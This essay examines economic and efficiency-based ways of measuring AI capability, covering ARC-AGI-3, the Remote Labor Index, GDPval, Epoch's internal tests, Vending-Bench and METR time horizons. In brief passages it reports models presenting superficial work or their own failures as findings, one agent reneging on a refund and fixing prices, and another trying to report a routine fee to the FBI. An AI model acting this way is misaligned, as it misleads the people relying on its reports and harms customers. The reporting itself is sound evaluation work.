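Hanson doubted that anyone could say which features of an arbitrary system should be called intelligence, even with a complete set of curves. A dispute in July 2026 shows why. It concerned ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which an AI system has to work out the rules and the aim for itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's model scored 7.8% in the official test, which discarded its reasoning after each move. The model scored 38.3% with two settings switched on, one that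 kept its reasoning between moves and one that summarised old material instead of cutting it off.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a threefold gain, so the two percentages may not come from exactly the same comparison. The effect was still large. In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the new settings, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

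An economist could treat memory between moves as a feature of the system and estimate how much it adds to the score. The estimate would not show whether the memory is part of the system's intelligence or a tool it uses. We usually count a person's memory as part of the person and a notebook as a tool, but an AI system's memory fits either description. OpenAI argues that a benchmark always measures the setup as well as the model.

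François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC tests, accepts general-purpose settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost, but he rejects software made for the benchmark. An experiment with Duke University supports this distinction. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with the help of hand-crafted software, then 0% on an unfamiliar one. Much of the skill behind the first score evidently came from the people who wrote the software.

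A reader had raised the same difficulty in 2008, in the comments on *Optimization*. The reader imagined two identical computers buried on the Moon, only one of which had enough energy nearby to get out, and asked whether the energy should count as part of the system. The reader also expected to be able to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but at best a wooden bicycle on a desert island. A production function can list energy, tools and reference works as inputs, but someone still has to decide which resources are inputs and which are part of the system. A different decision can reverse a ranking of systems.

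### Inputs that can be added up

Both ratios and cost curves need fungible (interchangeable) inputs. Yudkowsky noted that programmers use fungible resources to make things that are mostly not fungible. This makes output harder to measure, but it makes inputs easier to measure for AI than for people. A data centre can meter almost everything a model uses, while nobody can measure the memories a person draws on to write an essay.

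Operations are the unit closest to the one in Yudkowsky's example. But a program can often save operations by storing more, so counting operations alone rewards a system for memorising answers. Tokens are easy to count, but tokenisers differ, and a token from a large model takes more computing than a token from a small one. Energy can be measured in the same unit for a brain and a chip, but a model's energy use also depends on its hardware, so the model will appear to improve when it runs on better chips.

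Economists make unlike inputs comparable by valuing them at market prices, so memory, processors and electricity can all be measured in dollars. But when a company halves its prices, its model's cost per task also halves, even though the model hasn't changed. Yudkowsky objected that market prices leave valuation to hedge funds, and that a society with stupid hedge funds gets stupid valuations. This seems less worrying for electricity than for an original idea, since electricity has many buyers who know what it is worth to them.

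The cost per task also leaves out the cost of making the system. Looking up an answer in a precomputed table costs little, but compiling the table may have been very expensive. Yudkowsky's first post on the subject offered a second option that takes this into account, measuring how much earlier cognitive work it took to get the same result with equal or fewer resources. It is not obvious how to divide that earlier work among the answers. If a model costs $1 billion to train and answers a billion questions, training adds $1 to the cost of each answer. If it answers ten billion, training adds 10 cents, so the model would seem more efficient just because people used it more.

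A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* defined a resource as something that is useful for several goals but, once used for one, is unavailable for the others. A delivery program should save fuel because it could use that fuel to deliver tomorrow's parcels. But an agent with only one goal has no other use for its fuel, so we shouldn't mark it down for using the whole tank. The commenter concluded that dividing by resources makes sense only for intermediate goals.

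### Efficiency in current tests

The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, which runs Chollet's tests, publishes charts close to what Hanson had in mind. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task, with lines connecting the same model's results at different levels of reasoning. The lines typically flatten as reasoning time increases. ARC Prize says it includes cost because true intelligence means solving problems efficiently as well as solving them.

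*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test of static visual puzzles, at a computing cost of $0.20 per task. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25%.

The price of a fixed level of performance can fall faster than scores rise. On the first set of ARC puzzles, OpenAI's o3 cost about $4,500 a task, and GPT-5.2 got a similar score a year later for about $12. Most of the saving came from running fewer attempts in parallel, so the technology did not become almost 400 times as efficient. Economists distinguish between moving along a curve and shifting it. If the owner of system X cut its budget from $100 to $1, its cost would fall by 99% and its score by only 10 points, with no improvement in the system. To show that the curve has shifted, we need to compare the old and new models at the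 same budget.

ARC-AGI-3 builds efficiency into the score, but it counts actions in the game instead of money. For each level:

score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The human figure comes from the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. If that person needed 10 actions and the AI system needed 100, the ratio of 10% is squared and the system scores 1%. According to The Decoder, the squaring is meant to devalue brute force. Later levels count for more than earlier ones.

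The exponent can change rankings as well as scores. Suppose a person takes 10 actions on each of two equally weighted levels. System A takes 15 actions on each level, while system B takes 10 on the first and 100 on the second. Without squaring, A leads by 67% to 55%. With squaring, B leads by about 50% to 44%.

When the test appeared in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had scored 100%, Faisal reports, though only with a special test setup. The score needs to be reported with the cost because it doesn't reflect how much computing a system does between moves, and a system that thinks for an hour before each action can still get full marks.

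*Intelligence per Watt* (2025) instead divides a model's accuracy by the power it draws. Suppose a small model answers 60% of questions correctly at 20 watts and a large one answers 90% at 300 watts. The small model gets 3 percentage points per watt and the large one gets 0.3. This ratio is useful for choosing a model to run on a phone, but it would be odd to call the small model ten times as intelligent when it may be unable to answer the harder questions however much power it draws. Watts also measure the rate of energy use, not the total, so a model that takes ten times as long at the same power uses ten times as much energy but has the same ratio.

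### Efficiency at learning

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and how hard it is to generalise from these to the tasks. Priors are what the system starts with, such as built-in knowledge of objects or numbers. Skill at a particular task is a product of intelligence but doesn't measure it, because a developer can produce as much skill as they like by supplying enough built-in knowledge or practice.

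If two systems with the same priors practise an unfamiliar game for ten hours, and one then scores 40 and the other 70, the second is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. A third system that reaches 90 after 10,000 hours is the most skilful, but it has not shown that it learns as well as the second. Deep Blue's chess would be little evidence of intelligence by this definition, because its skill came from its programmers.

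This approach gives a quite different result from measuring cost per task. The winning system in 2025 cost only 20 cents a task, but it needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic practice puzzles to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2. Every puzzle in the test was solved by at least two members of the public, though they had no training. People do bring a lifetime of seeing and handling objects to the test, which is why Chollet wants tests to rely on priors that people and machines can share.

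His definition is hard to apply to commercial models because outsiders don't know how much practice the models have had. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, almost four times the previous record. ARC Prize attributed this to better reasoning, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the test's format became public and may have trained it on similar puzzles. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by far less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. It did well on a game with common mechanics but did worse than its predecessor on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results suggest that practice accounts for some of the gain on ARC-AGI-3, though they don't show how much.

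Learning curves can also cross, so anyone who ranks systems by how efficiently they learn must decide how long to let them practise. In Legg and Veness's experiment, the agent that ranked first after 100,000 cycles did not rank first when the agents had less time, because it learned slowly.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that such a broad concept reduces to it. I think that is right, because a mathematician who could no longer learn might still prove theorems that nobody else could, and few people would say they had no intelligence left. Chollet's definition is a good corrective to tests that reward memorising, but it leaves out the use of skills a system already has.

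### Dividing resources inside the system

Systems have budgets of their own to manage. Omohundro's resource balance principle describes how an ideal AI would do this. Suppose a delivery program has four seconds of computing to share between planning the route and planning how to load the van. Each second adds this much expected utility:

| Task | First second | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
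| Route | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Loading | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The best plan is two seconds for each task, for a total expected utility of 28. Moving a second from loading to the route would lose 4 and gain 3, and moving one from the route to loading would lose 6 and gain 2. If the program could divide its time into arbitrarily small amounts, the last bit of computing would add the same expected utility in both tasks. Expected utility thus gives a designer a common unit for comparing algorithms, for example by asking whether a new routing method adds more per second than the old one.

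The principle is hard to apply in practice because working out the best division also takes time. If the program uses one of its four seconds to do this, the best it can achieve with the other three is 10 + 8 + 6 = 24. A careless split of three seconds for the route and one for loading would have given it 27.

An agent can reason about its own reasoning, but it can never fully account for the computation this takes. Suppose we subtract a penalty for thinking from the utility of each plan and tell the program to maximise what is left. Ortega and colleagues object that this creates a new problem, usually harder than the first, which also takes thinking to solve. Penalising that thinking creates a third problem, and so on without end.

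Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian avoid the regress by defining a bounded optimal agent as one that runs the best program its machine can run, so the designer has to search for that program. Ortega and colleagues instead describe an agent that simply tries to maximise utility until it runs out of resources at a moment it could not foresee. To an outside observer, it looks as if the agent was deliberately trading utility against the resources used in deliberating.

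### A price on thinking

*An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence* (Ortega and Braun, 2010) derives a formula for this trade-off from three axioms. The first is that if an agent is more likely to do one thing than another, we can treat the likelier one as more desirable. The other two are that utilities are real numbers and that they add up across combined events, apart from a constant. Together, the axioms imply that utility is proportional to the logarithm of probability, apart from a constant, so utility and information have a fixed exchange rate.

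An agent starts with habits, described by a probability Q(x) for each option x. After deliberating, it has new probabilities P(x), chosen to maximise:

Σ P(x) × U(x) − price × Σ P(x) × log₂( P(x) / Q(x) )

The best new behaviour maximizes expected utility minus λ times the information, in bits, needed to change the habits into that behaviour. Here λ is the amount of utility subtracted for each bit. The best new probabilities are proportional to Q(x) × 2^(U(x)/λ), where Q(x) is the probability of x under the old habits and U(x) is its utility.

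Suppose the van program takes the fast road half the time out of habit. The fast road has an expected utility of 7 and the slow road 6. The best behaviour then depends on the price:

| Price per bit | Chance of the fast road | Information used | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 bit | 7 |
| 0.25 | 94% | 0.68 bits | 6.94 |
| 1 | 67% | 0.08 bits | 6.67 |
| 4 | 54% | 0.005 bits | 6.54 |

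At a price of zero, this is ordinary maximisation of expected utility. At a price of 1, always choosing the fast road uses a full bit and leaves 7 − 1 = 6, which is worse than the 6.5 from habit alone. Choosing it two thirds of the time is best and leaves about 6.58. Behaviour that looks sloppy may therefore be sensible once the resources used in thinking are counted.

The formula uses a single price to summarize every limit on the agent, including time, memory and energy. Ortega and colleagues state this as their central assumption, and it is open to Hanson's criticism of "resources". Counting in bits can also badly understate the work involved. At a constant price per bit, an 80-bit choice costs twice as much as a 40-bit one, although blind search would need a trillion times as many tries. The formula suits an agent whose resource use rises in proportion to information, but it depends on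 this relationship without establishing it.

We can't estimate an agent's price from its behaviour alone, because only the ratio of utility to price affects what the agent does. If the program takes the fast road 67% of the time, the roads may differ by 1 unit at a price of 1 per bit, or by 10 units at a price of 10. Even if we could measure the price, treating a low price as intelligence would have the fault that Hanson identified at the beginning. The price may be low because the agent has better methods or because its owner bought a bigger computer.

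### Why balance does not reveal power

The resource balance principle is no better as a measure of what a system can do in the world. A second delivery program might get a tenth as much from every second of computing, with gains of 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the route and 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for loading. Its best plan would also be two seconds for each task, but its total would be 2.8 instead of 28. An observer watching how the programs divided their time would find both perfectly balanced and could not tell which was ten times as effective.

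Balance also depends on the program's estimates. If it wrongly predicts that careful loading prevents traffic jams, it may spend three seconds on loading and one on the route, and by its estimates no change to that split would help. The observer has to look at the deliveries to discover the mistake.

Yudkowsky applied this argument to whole economies. Market prices reflect the relative values of land, labour and metal in an economy, much as the delivery program values a second on each task. Prices are convenient for comparing two firms within that economy, but they don't measure how smart the economy is, because a more capable system might value the same resources quite differently.

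## Valuing output at market prices

The simplest economic measure of an AI system is what its output would sell for. If clients pay $200 for a logo and $600 for a floor plan, a system that produces one of each has done $800 worth of work. The tester doesn't have to decide how many logos a floor plan is worth, because buyers and sellers have already set the prices. A price is also evidence that somebody wanted the work done, and most test items such as mazes and letter sequences lack that evidence.

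### Definitions of AGI by economic value

OpenAI's 2018 charter bases its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) on this idea, describing AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition rules out Deep Blue without listing the environments that count, but it doesn't specify how to measure "most". Suppose an economy has 60 clerks earning $30,000 each and 40 engineers earning $100,000 each. A system that outperforms every clerk but no engineer can do 60% of the jobs, which account for only 31% of the wages.

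The definition of AGI mattered legally because Microsoft's original licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI. In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had agreed that OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

Accountants can check profits more easily than anyone can check whether a system can do "most economically valuable work". But profit depends on the business as well as the technology. Apple earns roughly $100 billion a year, mostly from phones. A laboratory with an extremely capable system might earn much less than that if three rivals had equally good systems and competed on price.

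In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. They gave no profit figure in their announcement. That August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term" because people use it to mean different things.

Other definitions compare AI with experts and leave money out. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the management professor Ethan Mollick uses AGI to mean an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He judged in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 almost met this definition. He points out that it excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. A system could therefore meet his definition and still fall well short of OpenAI's.

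### Freelance projects at the price a client paid

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI systems on paid work that freelancers had already done. They collected 240 projects, mostly through the freelance platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, game design and data analysis. Each project came with the client's brief, any files the freelancer had received, the finished work, and the time and price the freelancer reported. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

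An AI agent gets the same brief and files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether it is at least as good, in the sense that a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. A second measure, dollars earned, adds up what the freelancers charged for those projects. The launch results in October 2025 were:

| Agent | Automation rate | Dollars earned, out of $143,991 |
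|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $1,720 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | $858 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | $1,280 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | $1,180 |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | $520 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | $210 |

Grok 4 completed five projects and GPT-5 completed four, but GPT-5's were worth more. Their ranking therefore depends on whether projects count equally or by price. With so few successes, one expensive project could change the ranking by price.

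The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds, because nearly all the projects failed. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. However, the researchers audited every success to remove false positives.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had raised the best automation rate to 15.8% by July 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Part of the gain came from giving the agents more than thirty professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would.

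The same update explains why people still do the judging. The researchers built an AI judge and calibrated it on earlier models, but it gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, almost three times the rate human judges gave. For one bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was crude and malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI judges are weak at operating that kind of software for the same reason AI workers are.

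Mazeika and colleagues also track what they call autoflation, the fall in the cost of getting the whole set of projects done by the cheapest successful method:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(human price, cheapest successful AI cost) / Σ human price

Suppose two projects are priced at $200 and $600. An AI system completes the first for $20 and fails at the second, so a human does that one. The total cost falls from $800 to $620, and autoflation is 22.5%.

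The formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts, which a client also has to pay for when they don't know in advance which projects will succeed. The July tests allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If every attempt used the full amount, a success rate of 15.8% would mean spending about $950 for each acceptable result, compared with the $633 that the average freelancer charged. Many attempts cost less than the limit, so the true figure is lower, but somebody also has to check each result.

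### Side-by-side comparison with professionals

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, tests AI systems on tasks from 44 occupations in the industries that contribute most to the US economy. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks based on their own work. Other professionals then compared an AI system's output with a human expert's without knowing which was which. At launch, they rated the output of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's in just under half of the comparisons.

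Three months later, GPT-5.2 won or tied in 70.9% of comparisons (Buntz, 2025, *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*). OpenAI has since moved to an internal successor, GDPval v2, which has longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on that test than GPT-6 Astra (IBTimes UK, 2026, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*).

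GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on GDPval but completed 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, although both tests are meant to measure economically valuable work. GDPval's tasks are well specified, and many of them call for a document or a spreadsheet. The Remote Labor Index uses whole freelance commissions, which often involve video, sound or 3D models. Because "economically valuable work" covers both, readers can't tell from the phrase alone which score to believe.

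Some critics think GDPval samples the wrong parts of the economy. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues call it a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP, because AI's impact is so uneven. They argue that many tasks already don't justify the price of a top model. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in eleven fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, law and biology. It leaves out government and real estate. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%, followed by Fable 5.2 with 16.4%.

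Both scores would be higher if the models' safety filters did not block some tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Kan and colleagues are torn about whether to count these tasks as failures. A blocked task is worth nothing to a customer, so a measure of usefulness should count it as a failure. But the filter doesn't make the underlying model less capable, so a measure of intelligence probably shouldn't.

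### Epoch AI's own jobs

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. Its first round used six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements a human employee would have to meet.

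They warn that meeting 65% of the requirements does not mean a model is 65% of the way to automation, since the requirements it meets may be the easy ones. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with an output limit so tight that 22% of the runs were unable to return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's house style.

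The value of such work doesn't rise in proportion to its score. If a task takes an employee four hours, and checking and repairing an AI draft takes three, the draft saves one hour. If the repairs take an hour longer, the draft saves nothing, even if its score is the same. Hong and colleagues consider this a possible reason AI's economic effects lag behind its benchmark results.

In November 2026 Epoch tested Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of its general capabilities index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the comparison met the standard for an employee. Epoch is small and its work is unusual, so the result is weak evidence of how well the models would do accounting or nursing. But its staff know exactly what they would accept from a colleague, and few benchmark designers can claim to know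 that about the jobs they test.

Epoch had already removed one task, basic chart-making, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Removing such tasks makes sense for tracking what AI still can't do, but it also means the average score can stay flat while AI takes over more of the office's work.

### Running a business

Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs published in February 2025, scores an AI agent by its final net worth after running a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays a daily fee of $2, and has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and collect the takings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But the models failed badly in some runs, and in one of them Claude tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

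A second version, released in November 2025, simulates a full year. Gemini 3 Pro led at launch with a final balance of about $5,500, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make roughly $63,000.

Cans of drink are interchangeable, so adding up the revenue from them makes sense. The score also depends on how well an agent stays organized over a long period, which short tests don't measure. But a business can make money at other people's expense. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, and that it fixed prices with competitors in a version of the test with several machines. Both increase profit without adding to the value of what the machine supplies.

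### Human working time as the unit

The evaluation group METR measures work in hours of human labour. It times skilled programmers on a range of software tasks, then runs AI agents on the same tasks. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human time, at which a fitted curve gives it a 50% chance of success. In a simple version of the curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of three-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 29% of 30-hour tasks. The formula doesn't include the AI's own working time, and a model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in minutes.

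These are the horizons that Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives for several generations of models:

| Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |

The long-run trend was a doubling about every seven months, and The Indian Express reported in 2026 that it had sped up to every three or four months. The unit is useful partly because it can compare models whose abilities are too far apart for any ordinary exam. We would learn almost nothing about Opus 4.6 from an exam that GPT-3.5 could partly pass.

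The recent figures are very uncertain. METR's range for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and few were left to test where it would fail. METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task might change an estimate of about 14 hours to 8 or 20. Longer tasks would help, but Lee calculates that timing one programmer on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

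### Witkin's criticism

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart is almost no help in judging whether AI will replace workers. METR's tasks are scored automatically and involve no dealings with other people or agents, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. METR itself listed these differences from real work and rated its tasks for "messiness". On the messier half, no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks that should have been the headline result.

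He also questions the data. METR drew 97 of its 170 tasks from a collection called HCAST. Those 97 tasks fall into 46 families, of which Witkin traced 35. Eleven of the 35 consist of tasks with published solutions, and another ten consist of tasks that are public, so models may have been trained on them. The human times come from about three successful attempts per task, mostly by people in METR's professional network. METR paid these people by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly.

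METR also paid bonuses, which weakens the point about pay. Suppose a programmer earns $80 an hour on a task that takes people four hours on average. Succeeding earns a bonus of half the hourly rate times the average time, or $160, and being the fastest earns a further bonus of the full rate times the average time, or $320. Someone who could win by finishing in three hours would make $720 in total. If they stretched the job to five hours and lost the speed bonus, they would make $560, so working slowly benefits only someone with little hope of being the fastest.

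Using a small, unrepresentative group of programmers affects the level of the curve more than its slope. If METR's programmers took twice as long as typical ones on every task, the true horizon for Opus 4.6 would be 6 hours instead of 12, and GPT-4's would be 2 minutes instead of 4. The horizon would still have grown 180-fold. However, public solutions could inflate the slope if newer models remember more of them, and the slope would also be wrong if the error in the programmers' times is larger for long tasks than for short ones.

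METR's staff have accepted part of the criticism. David Rein wrote that METR "really" means it when it calls the Opus 4.6 measurement extremely noisy. METR has also published evidence that fits poorly with its own chart. In a 2025 trial, programmers using AI tools believed they were about 20% faster but were 19% slower. A 2026 follow-up found a speed-up of about 20%, which is useful but much smaller than a horizon of several hours might suggest.

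Witkin is right that nobody should read the chart as a forecast of unemployment, but calling it nearly useless goes too far. Three baseline times per task are enough to show a real difference between models separated by a factor of hundreds on the same tasks.

### When ability rises and revenue falls

Suppose a translation costs $100. An AI system then cuts the price to $0.10, and people buy ten times as many. For each translation originally sold, revenue falls from $100 to 10 × $0.10, or $1. The market value of translation has fallen by 99%, even though output has grown tenfold and the technology has improved greatly.

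Revenue would rise only if people bought more than a thousand times as many. People sometimes buy vastly more when the price falls, but how much more depends on what they want the product for, and the system's ability doesn't determine that. Epoch AI estimates that the price of AI falls 13-fold a year, so a seller whose prices followed that trend would have to sell 13 times as much each year to keep its revenue constant.

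Most of the lost revenue has gone to the customers. Anyone who was already willing to pay $100 now keeps $99.90. People who buy the extra translations also gain, though usually less, because they would not have paid the old price. Neither gain appears in the seller's accounts.

A price measures what one more unit is worth to buyers, given how many they already have and who else is selling. Water is cheap and diamonds are expensive, although people would give up diamonds first, because another litre of water is easy to get. A price can also rise with no improvement in the product. If one company had the only translation system, it might charge $50 for the same work that would fetch $0.10 in competition with ten others, and the extra revenue would reflect the lack of competition.

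OpenAI's charter definition has a related problem if people value work at current prices. Suppose AI can do $60 of every $100 worth of work, so it outperforms people at "most" of it. If competition then cuts the price of that work by 99% and quantities stay the same, AI's share is worth $0.60 and the remaining human work is worth $40. AI now does about 1.5% of the work by value, so it could fail the definition even though it can still do all the same work.

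### What fixed prices, hours and blind comparison avoid

The Remote Labor Index avoids this fall in revenue by valuing each project at the price the freelancer charged. An AI system that completes a $200 logo project is credited with $200, even if the price of logos later changes. National statisticians use a similar method when they measure economic growth at constant prices.

Measured growth in output depends on which year's prices are used. Suppose people buy one translation and one hour of legal advice, at $100 each. AI then cuts the price of a translation to $0.10 and people buy ten, while nothing changes for legal advice. At the old prices, total output rises from $200 to $1,100 (450%). At the new prices, it rises from $100.10 to $101 (less than 1%). Economists usually handle this problem by updating the prices often or averaging the two results. These remedies work best when relative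 prices change slowly, which a very capable AI system would make unlikely.

Fixed prices also preserve any oddities of the original market. The freelance projects represent over 6,000 hours of work valued at about $144,000, or less than $24 an hour, while METR paid its programmers at least $50 an hour. The gap is due partly to skill and partly to where freelancers live and how many others bid for the job.

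Measuring tasks in hours removes prices altogether. A three-hour task stays a three-hour task however cheaply AI can do it, provided testers time people working without AI. But a longer task isn't necessarily harder. For someone who can spot the flaw in an argument, doing so takes less time than copying out a thousand addresses. Lee notes that GPT-5 could do tasks 5,400 times as long as GPT-2 could, and puts "harder" in quotation marks when he converts length into difficulty.

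On software tasks, the time a task takes a person seems to be a reasonable guide to how hard it is for AI, but this fails on freelance work. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall as projects took people longer, and if anything rose slightly. Models finished in minutes some illustrations and programs that would take a person hours, but couldn't transcribe music or playtest a game, which a skilled professional does quickly. Human completion time also can't measure the difficulty of problems that no human can solve.

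Blind comparison doesn't require pricing or timing each task, and it prevents graders from marking work down because a machine produced it, whereas graders in the freelance index know which deliverable is the professional's. But a blind comparison doesn't show how much better the preferred work is, and once a system wins every time, its score can't rise. Prices also still affect which tasks designers choose. GDPval covers industries chosen by their share of GDP, so a kind of work that AI made almost free would eventually drop out of a test built the same way.

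### Goods that no market has priced

Yudkowsky also complained in 2008 that market prices leave valuation to hedge funds. In the comments on Overcoming Bias, he asked how an economist would measure output when it is a hypothesis, a design for a new drug or a plan to rescue an economy. An economist can record whatever people pay for it, but someone designing an AI can't rely on that, because the AI, like a hedge fund, has to value the output itself.

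As he observes, two copies of a file are worth about as much as one, so adding up the price of every copy would overstate the value of a system's output. A client who pays $200 for a logo won't pay $200 for the same logo again, so a system that produced it a hundred times would not have done $20,000 worth of work. A test can avoid this problem by counting each project once, as the Remote Labor Index does. In a real market, however, a thousand customers may each buy the same file. Revenue then depends on how many people want it, and a popular game will earn more than a theorem that took far more ingenuity to prove.

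Yudkowsky also argued that a system often shows intelligence by making a priced good unnecessary. For example, a manufacturer might pay $100 to have a machine's manual translated. One AI system translates it perfectly and earns $100. Another redesigns the machine so that it needs no manual, and earns nothing for translation. The second system serves the manufacturer's real purpose better but would fail a test of translation. Yudkowsky applied the same argument to money, since people did not always use it and a sufficiently capable economy might replace it, in which case nobody could value that economy's inputs or outputs in dollars.

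Markets price human intelligence in the sense that people with higher IQs tend to earn more. Yudkowsky replied in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that this covers only variation within one species. He asked how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run their hedge fund. Presumably no one would pay a chimpanzee or a mouse anything for this, so wages could not rank the two by intelligence.

Hanson replied that giving up prices makes measurement even harder, because a market helps an observer group and measure inputs. He was clearly right about inputs, since processor time and memory are hard to add together without prices.

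His argument is weaker for outputs. The tests in use take their prices from jobs that people chose to commission, and clients commission what they think a person could deliver. If a system could do something nobody has thought to order, that work would have no price. This objection hardly matters yet for logos and floor plans, since even Fable 5 failed more than four fifths of the freelance projects. A tester who rejects prices must also still decide how many logos equal one floor plan. The automation rate counts every project equally, so one logo equals one floor plan.

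## Checking whether the scores measure one thing

Adding a score for logos to a score for floor plans gives a useful measure only if the two scores have something in common. The sum of a person's height and their bank balance, for example, is not a useful measure because the two are too unrelated.

Yudkowsky thought economics could measure things because it studies interactions that repeat in regular ways. In his reply to Hanson on 30 October 2008, he imagined a truck that is made from three units of steel and one unit of labour and carries five units of grain between Chicago and Manchester every week. The manufacturer can make another truck next month from much the same inputs, and if the numbers change, they change predictably. If no two things were interchangeable, every interaction would be new and an economist would have nothing to tabulate.

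Discoveries do not repeat like this, since nobody needs to discover the same theorem twice. Yudkowsky guessed that economists who studied science would count salaries and citations instead of working out how old knowledge and labour produce new knowledge, and he asked them to correct him if he was wrong. He was partly wrong, because in Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, the number of new designs each year is proportional to the number of researchers times the number of existing designs. But Romer counted every design the same, so he assumed the regularity that Yudkowsky was looking for.

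### From discoveries back to brains

Yudkowsky looked for the regularity in the learning that produces skills. A car designer and a hedge fund trader have different skills, learned at different schools that grew out of different academic traditions. But people created all of these traditions, and their brains develop from mostly the same genes, so the unique discoveries in each tradition came from shared learning algorithms.

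The first step, that very different discoveries come from similar brains, is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that intelligence is a single quantity. The same genes build the liver and the eye, yet doctors don't use one score for the health of both.

Yudkowsky also expected infants to differ less than adults, because people start out alike and become different by learning. That is plausible, but it would be true whether infants share one learning method or many.

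He then pointed out that without brains there would be no cars. Cars also depend on oxygen, but oxygen doesn't explain why one factory outperforms another. An economist needs an input that varies between factories to explain that.

The last step extends the idea beyond humans, and language models give it some support. They learned translation, chemistry and programming through one training method, predicting the next token. But they needed text about each subject, and developers now spend heavily on specialised training data for particular industries.

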